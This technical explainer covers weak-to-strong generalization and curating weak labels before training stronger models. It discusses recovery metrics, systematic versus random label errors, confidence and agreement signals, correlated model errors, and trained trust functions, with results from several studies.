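# Filtering, reweighting and correcting weak labels before training strong models

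## Weak labels, strong students and how recovered performance is measured

Machine-learning models usually learn a task from labelled examples, such as a question with its answer, a scan with its diagnosis, or two chatbot replies with the better one marked. Correct labels cost money, and for some tasks few people can supply them. Developers therefore often take labels from a cheaper, less reliable source, such as a small model or a non-expert. These are weak labels, and their source is the weak supervisor, which many papers call the "teacher". A gold label is one the developers treat as correct.

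A strong student is a model that learns from weak labels and is more capable than the supervisor that produced them. The student can end up better than its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization, but it can also learn the supervisor's mistakes. Label curation is meant to limit how many of those mistakes the student learns, and it happens before training. The curator estimates which weak labels are wrong and removes them, corrects them or gives them less weight, or chooses different examples to label in the first place.

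### The three-step experiment

Most current work on the problem follows a design that OpenAI published in December 2023. The worry behind it concerned people. Developers steer language models largely by having humans rate outputs, which works as long as the humans can tell a good output from a bad one. A model far more capable than its raters might write a million lines of code that no rater can follow, and the ratings would then be weak labels. No such model was available for testing, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the human's place and kept the gap in ability. Their procedure has three steps:

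1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on gold labels (that is, train it further on this one task). This model is the weak supervisor. Let it label a fresh set of examples that it has not trained on.
2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on those weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune the same large model on gold labels instead. Its performance is the strong ceiling.

The researchers then scored all three models against gold labels. They ran the procedure on models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and reward modelling (predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer).

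One reason to expect the student to do better than its labels is that a large pretrained model may already represent the task well. It then needs the weak labels only to identify which task is wanted, not to learn the task from scratch.

Humans can already be weak supervisors of strong models. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, and the best AI agent got 49 of the final answers right. They doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the problems, so a physicist who had to label the whole set alone would be a weak supervisor for that agent.

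A small model is still an imperfect stand-in for a human supervisor, and Burns and colleagues named two ways it may make the results look too good. First, future models will probably be very good at predicting what humans think because they train on human text, whereas the large models in the experiment had no particular practice at predicting small models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a bigger danger when the supervisor is human. Second, the large models had seen a great deal of competent human work on similar tasks during pretraining, which makes the knowledge easier to bring out. Researchers still use the design despite these limits. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a model with half a billion parameters supervise one with four billion.

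### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues summarised each experiment in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR). Later papers, among them *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), adopted it together with the three steps:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student has closed 10 of them, so PGR is 50%. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0%, one that matches the ceiling gets 100%, and one that scores below its supervisor gets a negative number.

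In the 2023 experiments, plain training on all the weak labels almost always produced a positive PGR, but the size varied a lot by task. On the language datasets, PGR exceeded 20% even for very weak supervisors and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess, it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, the task closest to how developers steer chatbots, it was usually around 10%. Adding an auxiliary confidence loss, which changes the training objective but not the data, raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% where the gap between supervisor and student was widest.

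### Recovery from the untrained student

PGR takes the supervisor as its zero point. Other researchers start from the large model as it was before any training on the task:

$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{untrained student}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{untrained student}}$$

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used this form, which they called "supervision gap recovered", in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* to compare training on easy questions with training on hard ones. They wanted the untrained model as the baseline because a large untrained model can far outperform a small model with plenty of training, as it did in their experiments. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) applies the same formula to weak labels.

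In the worked example, if the large model scored 65% before training, it has gained 5 points out of a possible 15, so recovery is 33%. If it started at 50%, recovery is 67%. PGR is 50% in both cases. Each measure equals one minus the student's shortfall (ceiling minus student) divided by the gap between the ceiling and that measure's baseline. For any student below the ceiling, the measure with the lower baseline therefore gives the higher percentage.

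Published results show that the two measures can differ widely in either direction. In one experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, a model with about one billion parameters labelled multiple-choice questions for a student with 13 billion. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), the supervisors had been fine-tuned on the task and initially performed better than their students. The PGR figures for both studies, and the recovery figure for Goel and colleagues, are calculated from the reported accuracies.

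| Case | Supervisor | Untrained student | Student | Ceiling | PGR | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, strong start | 60 | 65 | 70 | 80 | 50% | 33% |
| Worked example, weak start | 60 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 50% | 67% |
| Uzunoğlu and colleagues, unfiltered labels | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 83% | 12% |
| Goel and colleagues, average of 180 runs | 79.2 | 75.1 | 82.5 | 86.3 | 46% | 66% |

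In the third row, training on weak labels added less than one point of accuracy, even though the PGR was 83%. The untrained student's accuracy of 73.8% already corresponded to a PGR of 81%. PGR is the right measure of whether a student outperforms its supervisor, but the untrained student is a better baseline for judging whether the labels helped. A PGR is hard to interpret unless the untrained student's accuracy is reported with it.

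A student trained on weak labels can exceed the ceiling set by training on gold labels, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues report several recoveries above 100%. Goel and colleagues suggest this can happen because the weak supervisor is sometimes right where the gold-trained large model is wrong. On test questions where this was the case, students trained on weak labels were right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues estimate that the student could gain 14.1 points over its untrained performance, compared with the 11.2 points it gained from gold labels.

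### Random and systematic errors

Two sets of labels with the same error rate can produce very different students, depending on whether the errors form a pattern.

If every label in a yes-or-no task has the same chance of being flipped, whatever the input, and that chance is below one half, then most labels across many similar examples are still correct. The rule that best fits the labels is therefore the true rule, and the errors slow learning without biasing it. But if a supervisor consistently makes the same error on one kind of input, most labels for that kind of input are wrong, and adding more of them reinforces the wrong rule.

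Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, put both halves of this argument into a formula for the student's error. With independent errors, each weak label counts as a fraction $\lambda$ of a gold label. For a balanced yes-or-no task with flip rate $\eta$,

$$\lambda = 1 - H(\eta), \qquad H(\eta) = -\eta\log_2\eta - (1-\eta)\log_2(1-\eta).$$

At an error rate of 27.2% this comes to about 0.16, so 50,000 weak labels should be as useful as roughly 7,800 gold ones. Systematic errors add a second term that more weak labels cannot reduce.

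They tested this on the task of spotting cancer in images of lymph-node tissue. BiomedCLIP, a medical vision-language model, labelled 50,000 images and got 27.2% of them wrong. For comparison, they flipped 27.2% of the gold labels at random. They measured students by AUC, the chance that the student ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Students trained on the labels with random errors reached 0.94 to 0.96. Those trained on BiomedCLIP's labels stayed between 0.84 and 0.85, about the level of BiomedCLIP itself. The formula somewhat favoured random noise, since 5,000 gold labels alone gave 0.97, but students still did clearly better with random errors than with BiomedCLIP's systematic ones.

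Burns and colleagues had found the same thing with language-model features. They built supervisors that used only some of the student's internal features, so that the student could reproduce every mistake. The students barely outperformed these supervisors. When the researchers instead used equally accurate labels with random errors, the students became far more accurate than their labels. In a third version, the researchers randomly flipped some of a reproducible supervisor's answers, and the students recovered only to roughly that supervisor's accuracy. They had averaged away the random errors and kept the systematic ones. In an extreme test, the researchers wrote the supervisor's answer into every prompt, which made copying trivial, and average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

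The harm a label error does therefore depends on the student as well as on the label. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state this precisely for squared error and students whose predictions are linear in their training labels. In the simplest version of their model, a student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and none of the rest. They construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on self-training in vision-language models, adds that label errors are especially damaging where the model is already wrong, because further training then reinforces the mistake. Goel and colleagues have supporting evidence from 12 pairs of models, in which students gained more on tasks where their answers were less similar to the supervisor's (a correlation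 of −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy). They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which is a problem for anyone who plans to use one strong model to label data for another.

Recovered performance also depends on how long the student trains. In the 2023 experiments with large gaps between the models, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it began to fit the supervisor's errors, sometimes well before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on language tasks, but finding the peak requires gold labels. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) derives a similar pattern for small image networks with plentiful data, where the student first corrects the weak labels and overtraining can then undo some of the gain.

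Systematic errors can do less harm than random ones. On chest X-rays with 15 possible findings, Xu and colleagues found that BiomedCLIP's labels beat randomly flipped labels by about 0.03 to 0.04 AUC. Most of the findings are rare, so after 28% of the labels were flipped, false positives far outnumbered true ones. BiomedCLIP could only separate normal scans from abnormal ones, but that still gave information about most of the diseases. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) points out that labels from weak sources can also be noisy and systematically biased at once.

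### Four things to do with a doubtful label

A curator usually begins with a reliability score, a number that estimates how likely a given weak label is to be correct. What happens next is easiest to see in the quantity that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\ell\big(f(x_i), \tilde y_i\big)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the student's answer to example $i$, $\tilde y_i$ is the weak label, $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch, and $w_i$ is the example's weight, normally 1. The curator can change the weight or the label.

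- **Drop it.** Setting $w_i$ to zero removes the example. Two figures describe the result: the retention rate, which is the share of examples kept, and purity, the share of kept labels that are correct. On the tissue images, keeping only BiomedCLIP's more confident labels left about 51% of them and raised purity from 72.8% to 83.6%.
- **Lower its weight.** A value between 0 and 1 keeps the example but reduces its pull on the student. One recipe in Wen and colleagues sharply discounts examples where the weak label conflicts with a signal read from the strong model's internal activations.
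- **Replace it.** Relabelling leaves the weight alone and puts another answer in place of $\tilde y_i$, often the strong student's own prediction or a blend of the two. The example stays in the data, and any mistake in the new answer goes in with it.
- **Pay for a better one.** An expert or another costly source supplies a gold label. Budgets rarely stretch beyond a small trusted subset, so the curator has to decide which examples deserve the money.

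Strict curation makes the remaining labels more accurate, but the doubtful labels it removes tend to be on inputs that are difficult for the supervisor, so the student may lose the hard examples it most needs. Lenient curation keeps those examples but also keeps more wrong labels, including systematic errors that a strong student can learn.

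## Estimating which weak labels are wrong without ground truth

Without ground truth, a curator has to judge weak labels by how models behave. A label may be wrong if the supervisor was unsure of it, the student disagrees with it, or a second supervisor gives a different answer. Each of these signals can serve as a reliability score without gold labels, but the curator needs some gold labels to test whether the score is accurate.

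### The supervisor's own confidence

The cheapest signal is the probability that the supervisor gave to its own answer. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer, but it shrinks with every extra token, so long answers would look unreliable just for being long. The usual fix is to average the logarithms over the $T$ tokens of the label:

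$$s(x,\tilde y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(\tilde y_t \mid x, \tilde y_{<t})$$

Labelling already produces this length-normalised log-probability, but the curator needs access to the token probabilities, which human supervisors and some commercial models don't provide. The score also works badly on long answers. Suppose a worked solution has 199 routine tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, followed by a wrong digit with a probability of 0.05. The geometric mean probability per token drops only from 0.950 to 0.936. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who used this score as a baseline, suggest that it is poorly calibrated on long chains of reasoning.

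The curator can also ask the supervisor how sure it is. Stated confidence takes only a few extra tokens and works with any model or person, but the numbers tend to be too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The overconfidence was worst on hard questions, which is a problem for a curator because most of the wrong labels are there. On easy questions, the models were often underconfident. In one test, the models guessed the age at which a person would die. On average, they put the chance of being within a year at 34.2%, when the true chance was 9.6%.

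Small models, the most likely weak supervisors, may be worse calibrated than average. On the same lifespan test, Claude Haiku 3 stated 79.8% confidence on average against an actual 53.0%. It also always gave round numbers, which produce ties that the curator has no way to rank. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 private questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

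### Asking the same question many times

Self-consistency estimates the supervisor's confidence from how often its answers agree, rather than from its own confidence estimate. The curator samples $K$ answers to the same question and computes the share that match the most common one. This needs no access to probabilities, but it takes $K$ times as much compute as a single label.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest audit of agreement between repeated answers as a signal of correctness. It pooled 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course. The participants sampled OpenAI's gpt-4.1 models 50 times per question on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions with four options) and AIME (competition mathematics). Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve comparisons, but the rank correlations were modest, between 0.20 and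 0.59.

The most consistent model was not the most reliable. On GPQA, the full-size gpt-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Anthropic's models showed a similar pattern in a smaller check, with high-agreement answers wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6. Ding suggests that later stages of training may concentrate a model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right.

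Some of the agreement came from the order of the options rather than the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, gpt-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, and its preferred answer stayed the same across orderings for only 35% of the questions. A model biased against option D will avoid it in all 50 samples, and the curator will treat that bias as confidence.

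Changing the prompt between samples exposes this kind of habit. Guo and Yang (2024), in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, reorder the options of multiple-choice questions and have GPT-4o reword open-ended ones. They then measure how scattered the supervisor's answers are. If $p_k$ is the share of the $N$ prompts that produced answer $k$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

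It is zero when every prompt produces the same answer and reaches its maximum, $\ln N$, when all the answers differ. Computing it requires $N$ labels per question, plus the rewording.

Their own example has five prompts, to which the supervisor answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%. The empirical probabilities are 1/5 for "2%", 2/5 for "5%" and 2/5 for "10%", so

$$H = -(0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.4\ln 0.4) \approx 1.05,$$

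out of a possible 1.61. There is no majority answer, because "5%" and "10%" have two votes each. Software that must return a single label will break the tie by some arbitrary rule, such as taking whichever answer came first, and even if one of the two is correct the rule may well pick the other. Self-consistency is 0.4 whichever it picks. It would also be 0.4 if one answer had two votes and three others had one each, although the answers would then be more scattered, with an entropy of 1.33. Guo and Yang avoid choosing a winner. They keep the half of the questions with the lowest entropy and train on all the answers to each one, so a tied question that made the cut would teach the student both answers.

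Rewording a prompt cannot reveal an error that the model repeats under every wording. In Ding's audit, participants wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions gpt-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every participant who ran the question.

### Checking labels against the student

Because the student is the more capable model, its disagreement with a weak label is some evidence that the label is wrong. The simplest score is the probability the student gives the weak label before training, $p_S(\tilde y \mid x)$, which takes one pass over each example. But the student will give low probability to correct labels on questions it gets wrong, and high probability to errors it shares with the supervisor. Dropping every label the student disagrees with may also be wasteful. Some of these labels are probably the most instructive, given the link Goel and colleagues found between dissimilar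 answers and larger gains.

A second check uses the student's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes an input. The curator splits the data into, say, five parts and fits a simple classifier on four of them to predict the weak label from the activations. The classifier then assigns a probability to each weak label in the fifth part, and that probability is the label's score. The curator repeats this until every part has been scored. The check requires only one pass of the student over the data and fitting a small model for each part. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has experimented with classifiers of this kind. Random errors get low scores because nothing in the activations predicts them, but the classifier can learn systematic errors along with the correct labels.

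The curator can also look at similar examples. After converting each input into a vector, the curator finds its $k$ nearest neighbours, $\mathcal N(x_i)$, and counts how many have the same label:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in\mathcal N(x_i)} \mathbf 1[\tilde y_j = \tilde y_i]$$

A wrong label among correct neighbours gets a low score, but if the supervisor mislabels most of a neighbourhood, its errors get high scores and the few correct labels get low ones. The result also depends on whether the vectors capture the right kind of similarity, because two questions can share most of their wording and have opposite answers.

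The last student-based signal requires training the student on all the weak labels and recording its loss on each example at several points. Networks tend to learn common patterns before exceptions, so a loss that stays high suggests a wrong label. The loss also stays high on rare or difficult examples with correct labels. It falls early on systematic errors, because the student can learn them along with the other common patterns.

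### Agreement between supervisors

When there is more than one supervisor, the curator can keep only the labels they agree on. Suppose two supervisors each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their errors are independent, and their wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. Both are right on 64% of the questions, and both choose the same wrong option on only 1.3%. Keeping the labels they agree on retains about 65% of the data and raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 98%, but it requires a second set of labels. These figures depend heavily on the errors being independent, which is not true of real models.

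### How to test a score

With gold labels for a few hundred examples, the curator can check a score in three ways.

The first is ranking quality, measured by AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct label scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half.

The second is calibration, which applies only to scores that are meant as probabilities. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the labels into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin, $\text{conf}_m$, with the share of its labels that are correct, $\text{acc}_m$:

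$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\big|$$

where $n_m$ is the number of labels in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. A related measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one), so it reflects both calibration and ranking.

The third is purity at a fixed retention rate, for example among the highest-scoring 30% of labels.

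These measures can disagree completely. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant score equal to the overall accuracy has no calibration error and yet cannot distinguish right from wrong, and *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUC alongside ECE for the same reason. The reverse can happen too. Take 1,000 weak labels, of which 700 are correct:

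| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| Value given to the 700 correct labels | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Value given to the 300 wrong labels | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.43 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Purity at 70% retention | 70% | 100% |

Score B is badly calibrated but would be perfect for filtering down to a fixed number of examples, which requires only a good ranking. Calibration matters when a curator wants to keep every label that is at least 90% likely to be correct, or to weight each label by its probability of being correct.

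AUC does not determine purity either, because it counts every pair of labels, including pairs near the bottom of the ranking that the curator would drop anyway. Purity also depends on how many labels were correct to begin with and how many the curator keeps. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained scores, which they call neural trust functions, on labelled data. Two of these had almost the same AUC on mathematics problems (0.83 and 0.84) but purities of 69% and 95%. Two scores can therefore be compared fairly by purity only on the same pool of labels and at the same retention rate. Purity estimates from small samples are also noisy. If 45 of 50 retained labels are correct, the estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 4 points.

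Ding compared three label-free signals on 50 GPQA questions answered by gpt-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. With so few questions, the differences could easily be due to chance. Averaging the signals' ranks lowered calibration error to 0.13, from at least 0.30 for each signal alone, but ranked the answers no better than self-consistency did. On AIME, stated confidence was almost useless because the model gave a readable number for only 3 of 50 problems.

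### DC-W2S: two kinds of consensus

Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026), in *DC-W2S*, combined agreement between supervisors with a check on neighbouring examples. Their aim was to train a process reward model, which scores each step in a chain of reasoning instead of only the final answer. The questions came from biology: if an experimenter suppresses one gene in a certain type of cell, does the activity of another gene change, and in which direction? Expert labels for millions of individual steps would cost far too much, so the researchers produced weak ones:

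1. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, wrote 351,000 chains of reasoning, containing about 4.2 million steps.
2. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged each step as correct or incorrect under three prompts that differed in how much background they supplied. Smaller Qwen3 models also continued the reasoning from each step eight times, and their vote depended on whether about half of the continuations reached the right final answer. A majority vote over all these sources set the step's label.
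3. The first reliability score, self-consensus, is one minus the variance of the votes. For yes-or-no votes the variance is at most a quarter, so the score runs from 0.75 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote.
4. The second score, neighbourhood consensus, is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. One version accepts only neighbours whose questions involve biologically similar genes.
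5. A cut-off on each score divides the steps into four groups.

Two features of the design limit what it can show about label-free scoring. First, both kinds of supervisor had access to the gold final answer, so only the step labels were weak. Second, the neighbourhood score measures whether the supervisors agreed about a step's neighbours, not whether those neighbours have the same label as the step. A step labelled "correct" could receive the highest possible score even if the supervisors unanimously labelled its 20 neighbours "incorrect".

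The researchers tested each reward model by having it pick the best of eight answers from Qwen3-4B. They scored the picks by F1, which combines the share of positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives found. A reward model trained on all the labels averaged 68.5 over four cell lines, one of which was absent from its training data. Training on labels from a single source gave 66.9, and a majority vote without a reward model gave 57.8. Replacing the 32-billion-parameter judge with a 4-billion-parameter one left the score almost unchanged at 68.6, perhaps because both were given the right final answer.

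The four groups differed in value on the held-out cell line:

| Step labels used in training | F1, held-out cell line |
|---|---|
| High on both scores | 63.4 |
| High self-consensus, low neighbourhood consensus | 60.6 |
| Low self-consensus, high neighbourhood consensus | 57.5 |
| Low on both scores | 52.4 |
| High on both, plus high self-consensus only | 64.2 |
| High on both, plus high neighbourhood consensus only | 64.7 |
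| High on both, plus low on both | 64.2 |

Training on every label from all 351,000 chains gave 64.0. Training only on the steps that were high on both scores, about 62% of the labels, did nearly as well, so the scores did identify labels that the student could do without. Selecting labels by these scores raised performance much less, since the best combination beat the full set by less than a point. Adding the apparently worst group to the best one helped slightly.

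Chan and colleagues selected whole chains of reasoning, aiming for equal shares of the four groups. They deliberately included doubtful steps rather than selecting by reliability alone, because chains full of unanimous votes tend to be easy. With 100,000 of these chains, F1 on the held-out cell line was about 64.5.

On a different task, linking genetic variants to diseases, the ordering of the groups did not hold. When the researchers used protein-sequence data to find biologically similar genes, training a reward model only on steps that were low on both scores led to 85.2% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for training only on steps that were high on both. Chan and colleagues suggest that the low-scoring group mixes real errors with steps that are correct but hard. They had no gold labels for the steps, so they could not measure any group's purity.

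### Errors that every checker shares

All of these scores depend only on model outputs. If the supervisor and all its checkers would answer A whether the truth is A or B, the score will be the same in both cases. Label-free scores therefore cannot flag an error that the supervisor makes confidently and its checkers repeat, so it matters in practice how common such errors are.

Correlated errors are common among language models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42% against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, so a checker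 from another developer should help somewhat. But more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. More accurate checkers therefore make fewer errors, but the ones that remain are harder to detect.

Suppose the two supervisors in the earlier example, each right 80% of the time, are both wrong on 12% of the questions instead of 4%, and choose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. They now agree on 79% of the questions, and 9% of the agreed labels are wrong instead of 2%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this combined effect by taking the questions that at least one model gets wrong and calculating the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In this example, that share rises from 4% to 26%. The problem is worse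 with yes-or-no labels, because two supervisors that are both wrong always agree.

Adding more models to a vote does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote may have done worse partly because weaker models outvoted the strongest one. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote did not always select the right answer.

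Using a language model to grade the labels has the same problem. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A strong model checking a weak supervisor is in this position. Goel and colleagues found that judges also favour models that resemble them, even after allowing for accuracy. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, however, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

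Models from different companies also make the same errors when they are confident. Ding compared gpt-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Where gpt-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same option in 10 of 14 cases, about twice the rate expected from each model's habits, and both tended to be highly self-consistent on those questions. All four models were wrong on six of the 46. A few GPQA questions seem to have faulty answer keys, so some of these "errors" may be correct answers. Identifying them would require establishing the right answers independently.

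## Training a predictor of label correctness on a labelled source set

A curator who has gold labels for a related task can train a small network to predict whether the supervisor's labels are correct, instead of relying on confidence or agreement alone. The supervisor answers the questions from the related task, the curator checks its answers against the gold labels, and the network trains on the results. It can then score the supervisor's labels on new questions that have no gold labels. If the supervisor gives wrong answers with high confidence on some kind of question, the network can learn to give those labels low scores, as long as the related task includes enough questions of that kind.

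Uzunoğlu and colleagues train neural trust functions on a labelled source set to predict, from the supervisor's activations, whether its labels are correct. Earlier studies had found that activations can indicate whether an answer is correct even when the output does not.

### From activations to a trust score

The method uses two datasets: a source dataset with gold labels, and a target dataset without them, on which the student will train.

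1. The supervisor answers every question in the source dataset. For each answer, the curator saves the supervisor's last-layer state at the final token it wrote. This is a vector $h_i$, which has 1,024 numbers for the smallest supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B.
2. The curator marks each answer as right ($z_i = 1$) or wrong ($z_i = 0$) by comparing it with the gold label.
3. A small network $\tau$ learns to predict the mark from the vector. Its output $t_i = \tau(h_i)$ lies between 0 and 1, and training minimises

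$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[z_i\log t_i + (1-z_i)\log(1-t_i)\big],$$

   which penalises the network most when it is confident and wrong. In some cases Uzunoğlu and colleagues also reweighted the two classes, since a supervisor may have far more wrong answers than right ones.
4. The supervisor labels the target dataset, and the network converts the vector from each answer into a trust score.
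5. The curator ranks the labels by trust score, keeps the top $n$ and trains the student on them.

Scoring costs very little, because the supervisor computes the vectors anyway while it writes its labels.

A trust function's performance depends heavily on which vector it uses. In tests on chess puzzles, using the final token of the answer gave an AUC of 0.96. Using the last token of the question, as the earlier P(IK) classifier does to predict whether a model knows the answer, gave 0.74. The question alone is somewhat informative, probably because it shows how hard the puzzle is, but most of the signal comes from the answer. Averaging over all the answer's tokens gave only 0.77, as did using the first of the model's 28 layers.

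AUC also rose with the number of gold labels, from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. These tests evaluated the score but not the students trained with it.

### How well the scores identify correct labels

Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested trust functions in three domains. In chess, the source and target were separate sets of puzzles from one collection. In the other two domains, they were different datasets with the same answer format.

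| Target | Source | Supervisor | AUC | ECE | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five knowledge benchmarks (average) | MMLU | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.92 | 0.03 | 98% |
| OMNI-MATH | MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 69% |
| MATH | GSM8K | Gemma3-1B | 0.84 | 0.14 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.91 | 0.02 | 95% |

The gap in purity between the two mathematics targets is partly due to differences between their pools. OMNI-MATH's problems are at olympiad level, and the curators kept 15% of the labels (416 of 2,749), compared with 7% (500 of about 7,500) for the easier MATH problems.

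AUC varied widely across the datasets in the knowledge average. It was between 0.997 and 1.000 on ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, which are all sets of school science questions. It was 0.85 on SciQ, another science set, and 0.76 on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. With OLMo2-1B as the supervisor, AUC fell to 0.78 on SciQ and 0.69 on SocialIQA, and purity on SocialIQA was 76%.

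An AUC of 1.000 is suspicious, and overlap between the source and target questions may explain it. The trust function was trained on about 100,000 labelled questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. That number matches MMLU's auxiliary training set, which has 99,842 questions according to TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test* page. The dataset's description, *cais mmlu*, lists ARC and OpenBookQA among the sources of those questions, but not SciQ or SocialIQA. The trust function was therefore probably trained on many of the target questions and their gold labels.

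Overlap could also explain a second result. Trust functions averaged an AUC of 0.82 when trained and tested on separate questions from the same benchmark, and 0.92 when trained on MMLU instead. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to MMLU's size.

### Knowledge questions

The students were eight models, three from the OLMo2 family and five from Qwen3. The smallest model in each family was the supervisor. On each benchmark, the curators kept as many labels as the supervisor had got right, up to 2,000. Counting the correct labels required gold labels for the target, which a real curator wouldn't have, but a small labelled sample would be enough to choose a cut-off.

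Every selection method kept the same number of labels, and the gold-trained students also got that number of examples. The gold result is therefore a ceiling only for that amount of data, and a student that beats it might not beat one trained on all the available gold labels. Recovery is always measured from the untrained student. The medians in this table are calculated from the published results.

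| How the curators chose labels | OLMo2-13B accuracy | OLMo2-13B recovery | Median recovery, eight students |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.7 | 12.2% | 79% |
| Supervisor's confidence | 75.1 | 17.6% | 81% |
| Confidence, with five worked examples in the prompt | 77.9 | 55.4% | 93% |
| Agreement between two supervisors | 76.7 | 39.2% | 73% |
| Public reward model | 78.4 | 62.2% | 60% |
| Neural trust function | 80.9 | 95.9% | 98% |
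| Gold labels | 81.2 | 100% | 100% |

Across the eight students, recovery with the trust function ranged from 93% to 114%. In a paired test on the individual questions, five students did not differ significantly from those trained on gold labels, one did significantly better and two did significantly worse. The researchers also tried two reward models and one verifier, which are general-purpose tools that score the text of an answer. Even when they chose the best of the three for each benchmark, it usually did worse than random selection.

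OLMo2-13B improved the most, from 12.2% recovery with random selection to 95.9%, but most of that came from one benchmark. On OpenBookQA its supervisor was right only 33.4% of the time, and training on a random selection of its labels lowered the student's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%. Trust selection raised it to 78.8%, close to the 80.0% from gold labels. Without OpenBookQA, recovery would have been 70% with random selection and 99% with the trust function. (PGR on all five benchmarks rose only from 83% to 99%.)

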